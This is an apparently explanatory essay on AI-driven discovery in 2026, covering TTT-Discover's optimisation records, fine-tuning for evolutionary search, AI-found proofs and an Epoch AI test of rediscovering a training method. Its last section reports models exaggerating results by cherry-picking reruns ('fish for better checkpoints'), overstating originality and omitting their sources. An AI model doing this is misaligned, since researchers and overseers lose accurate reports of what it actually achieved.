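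The improvements vary a lot in size. The new upper limit for the minimum overlap problem is 48 millionths lower than the old one, which is 16 times AlphaEvolve's improvement but only 2.5 per cent of the distance to the best known lower limit. In the geometry contest, TTT-Discover beat the winner by 65 points out of about 567,000. It didn't set a record for the second autocorrelation inequality or beat the best human entry on a second graphics-processor problem.

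### How much of the result came from training

Without reusing earlier solutions, the untrained model also beat AlphaEvolve on the minimum overlap problem, with a bound of 0.380906. This is three-eighths of the way from AlphaEvolve's bound to TTT-Discover's. A newer model and many attempts were therefore enough for a new result on this problem. Among the other problems, the model beat the best human result only on the second autocorrelation inequality, where an earlier AI result was even better. Its program for the graphics processor took about four times as long to run as the best human one.

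These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training, because TTT-Discover also reuses earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the effects of training and reuse for the graphics-processor problem, using the same number of attempts in each test. Their timings differ slightly from the official ones in the table above.

| Training | Reuse of earlier solutions | Fastest program (microseconds) |
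|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| For the average score | No | 5,329 |
| For the best score | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| For the average score | Yes | 1,986 |
| For the best score, with β fixed | Yes | 1,484 |
| For the best score, with β adjusted | Yes | 1,203 |

The method in the fourth row is close to FunSearch, since the model is frozen and only the solution in its prompt improves. This made the best program 2.6 times as fast. Training then made it another 1.7 times as fast, which took it past the best human program, which runs in 1,371 microseconds. Training without reuse achieved almost nothing, and so did training for the average score. The model had to be trained to set a record on this problem, but training only helped in combination with better prompts and a suitable objective.

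The comparison covers a single problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that a lucky early program can greatly help a search, so prompting may come closer on other problems. They also tested OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, with the same frozen model and the same number of attempts. It scored 0.70 on the cell data, compared with 0.71 for TTT-Discover. On the minimum overlap problem it reached only 0.380965, but its prompts had grown so long that many of the model's answers were cut short.

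On the graphics-processor problem, the untrained model remained far behind the trained one even after 25,600 independent attempts. But the trained model reached its best program through a series of improvements, and the untrained model might have been capable of each one individually. Training seems to have made useful next steps common enough for the search to keep progressing, since without training both the average and the best scores stopped improving.

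The new results came mostly from familiar techniques. For the minimum overlap problem, the model's program combined gradient descent, random hill climbing and simulated annealing, all textbook methods. For the first autocorrelation inequality, much of the progress followed an earlier human paper that used linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints. The model's later programs concentrated on the few constraints that mattered most at each stage. The organisers of the graphics-processor competition judged that the winning program used a strategy similar to the best human ones but executed it better. In Boden's terms, this is exploratory creativity, with some combination of known methods.

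TTT-Discover also depends on a score that shows small improvements. A proof is usually either right or wrong, so the method has no small improvements to build on. Yuksekgonul and colleagues consider this the method's most important limitation, and FunSearch has the same one.

### Practice on other problems

TTT-Discover trains a model on one problem and does not reuse the new weights. In *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (June 2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues tested whether a model could instead learn the general skill of improving solutions. They ran OpenEvolve on 371 optimisation tasks, using a Qwen model with 397 billion weights to propose changes, and recorded about 156,000 steps. In each training example, the input was an earlier solution with its scores and history, and the target was the large model's next version.

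Only 39 per cent of the recorded steps had improved the score, and Lee and colleagues trained mainly on these. On the minimum overlap problem, where lower scores are better, a model with 8 billion weights got 0.403585 before fine-tuning and 0.381236 after training on the improvements. When they also included the steps that had left the score unchanged or made it worse, the model got 0.492126, hardly better than the starting program.

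The fine-tuned models were tested inside OpenEvolve, on tasks kept out of the training data. On a set of mathematical, programming and computer-systems tasks, models with 2, 4 and 8 billion weights improved by between 1.6 and 3.4 per cent on average, and the 9-billion model improved by about 10 per cent. These averages depend heavily on a few tasks, and they leave out one programming contest on which three of the four original models scored zero. The 9-billion model's largest gain among the tasks counted was 65 per cent, for packing 26 circles into a square, and without it the average falls to about 4 per cent. Even after that gain, the radii of its circles added up to 1.94, against a record of about 2.64.

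There is some evidence that the models carried methods from one field to another, though it comes from one chosen example. On a programming-contest problem, the fine-tuned model tried a technique from recommender systems and another from numerical optimisation, while the original model kept returning to a single approach.

None of this produced a new mathematical record. Lee and colleagues also applied an open reproduction of TTT-Discover to the 8-billion-parameter model, with and without their fine-tuning. On the minimum overlap problem, fine-tuning improved the result only from 0.380956 to 0.380948, still worse than the best human result. TTT-Discover itself reached only 0.380932 with an 8-billion-parameter model. On two circle-packing problems, the model equalled the best known results with and without fine-tuning. The fine-tuning clearly helps small models with search, but reaching new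 results seems to depend much more on the underlying model.

### Proofs by general models

The best-known results of 2026 came from general models and include proofs, which FunSearch and TTT-Discover were not designed to produce. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes the mathematician Noga Alon, who called the problem arguably the best known in its field. In July, Claude Fable found a counterexample in higher dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when one set of polynomials can undo another. OpenAI then announced that an early version of its model Astra had solved ten more problems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves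 Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 in tokens.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 more results from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 per cent of these results fully solve the problem and another 27 per cent solve special cases. Of the 372 results, 42 per cent come with complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made substantial progress on roughly one in eleven.

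The model apparently needed much less search than the earlier systems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says nearly all the results came from a single agent with a single prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens. A TTT-Discover run generates around 400 million tokens, from 25,600 attempts of about 16,000 tokens each.

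djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with internal Claude models at Anthropic. djbinder also ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. Frequency of mention measures fame more than difficulty, but the change is far too large to be explained by the ranking method.

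Counterexamples, which a search can find without any deeper idea, made up a minority of AI results in two counts. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they accounted for a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21 per cent, in OpenAI's October release.

These results refute the claim that models can't produce anything both valuable and new to the world. It is less clear what kind of novelty they involve. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has no doubt that the October papers contain new ideas. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in all 372 could use them for many other things. One result is a method for computing Fourier transforms that is, in theory, slightly faster than the standard one for very large inputs.

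In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes his favourite trick, which is to replace a manifold (a kind of curved space) with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended their work. The trick and both papers turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, Sauer writes, "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative, and says that mathematicians themselves tend to have only a few tricks that they use again and again.

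A sceptic could fairly call this recombination, since the trick was already in the literature, but the model had to discover that it applied. In the earlier experiments with combined writing skills, the prompt named the skills, and users of personalised image generators specify both the subject and the setting, such as a dog and the Acropolis. If OpenAI's prompts only stated the problems, the model chose the combination itself, which is the hard part of combinational creativity. Outsiders can only partly check this, because OpenAI published the prompts for just ten of the results.

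It is also hard to tell how much people contributed to some of the year's results. In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Its agents had reached this proposed solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) describes the human research that preceded the solution and asks what should count as an AI discovery. People's contribution is easier to judge for the October results, at least if the model received only a single prompt.

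### What these proofs leave open about adaptation

All the models behind these proofs had gone through post-training, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much it contributed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post that the unit distance solution came from a general model that OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned to solve mathematical problems. This rules out a specialised mathematics model, and probably anything like TTT-Discover. The model's post-training may still have included mathematics, because general post-training now commonly includes reward training on problems whose answers a program can check.

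Post-training might have enabled these models to assemble proofs from lemmas they already knew, or the base models might have been able to find many of the proofs within a few thousand attempts. A company could test this by giving the base model the same problems, first with as many tokens as the post-trained model used and then with many more, and checking the answers automatically in Lean. The TTT-Discover experiments are the closest to this comparison, but they start from a model that OpenAI had already post-trained, so they only measure what further training adds.

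### An attempt to rediscover a training method

Success in mathematics doesn't guarantee similar success in other research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a better way of training language models. Their results were compared with self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Rediscovering SDPO would have been creative only in Boden's psychological sense, since people had already found it.

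Neither model came close to matching SDPO's improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of it but slowed training. After adjusting for speed and leaving out gains that didn't come from the method itself, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent, and they think Sol achieved this by copying older methods. They describe Fable 5's technique as no improvement. In the full report of the same name, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's gain at 2 per cent of SDPO's.

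Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best, so random variation looked like progress. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models' write-ups presented the methods as more original than they were and barely mentioned the earlier work they were based on.

Feedback probably explains much of the contrast with mathematics. Lean rejects a wrong proof however good it looks, and a program can score a step function exactly. A training experiment takes hours of computing and gives a noisy answer, so a model gets far fewer chances to learn which of its ideas work. The number of targets matters too. OpenAI's model made progress on about one in eleven open problems, so it would most likely have failed a test with just one of them. Epoch's test had only one target, although people had already shown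 that it was achievable.

Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. Fable 5 fell short of SDPO's results even in a separate run where it had the text of the paper. Two newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, also fell short. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the test with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, but the researchers recognised the source, partly because Astra had searched the starting code for SDPO by name.
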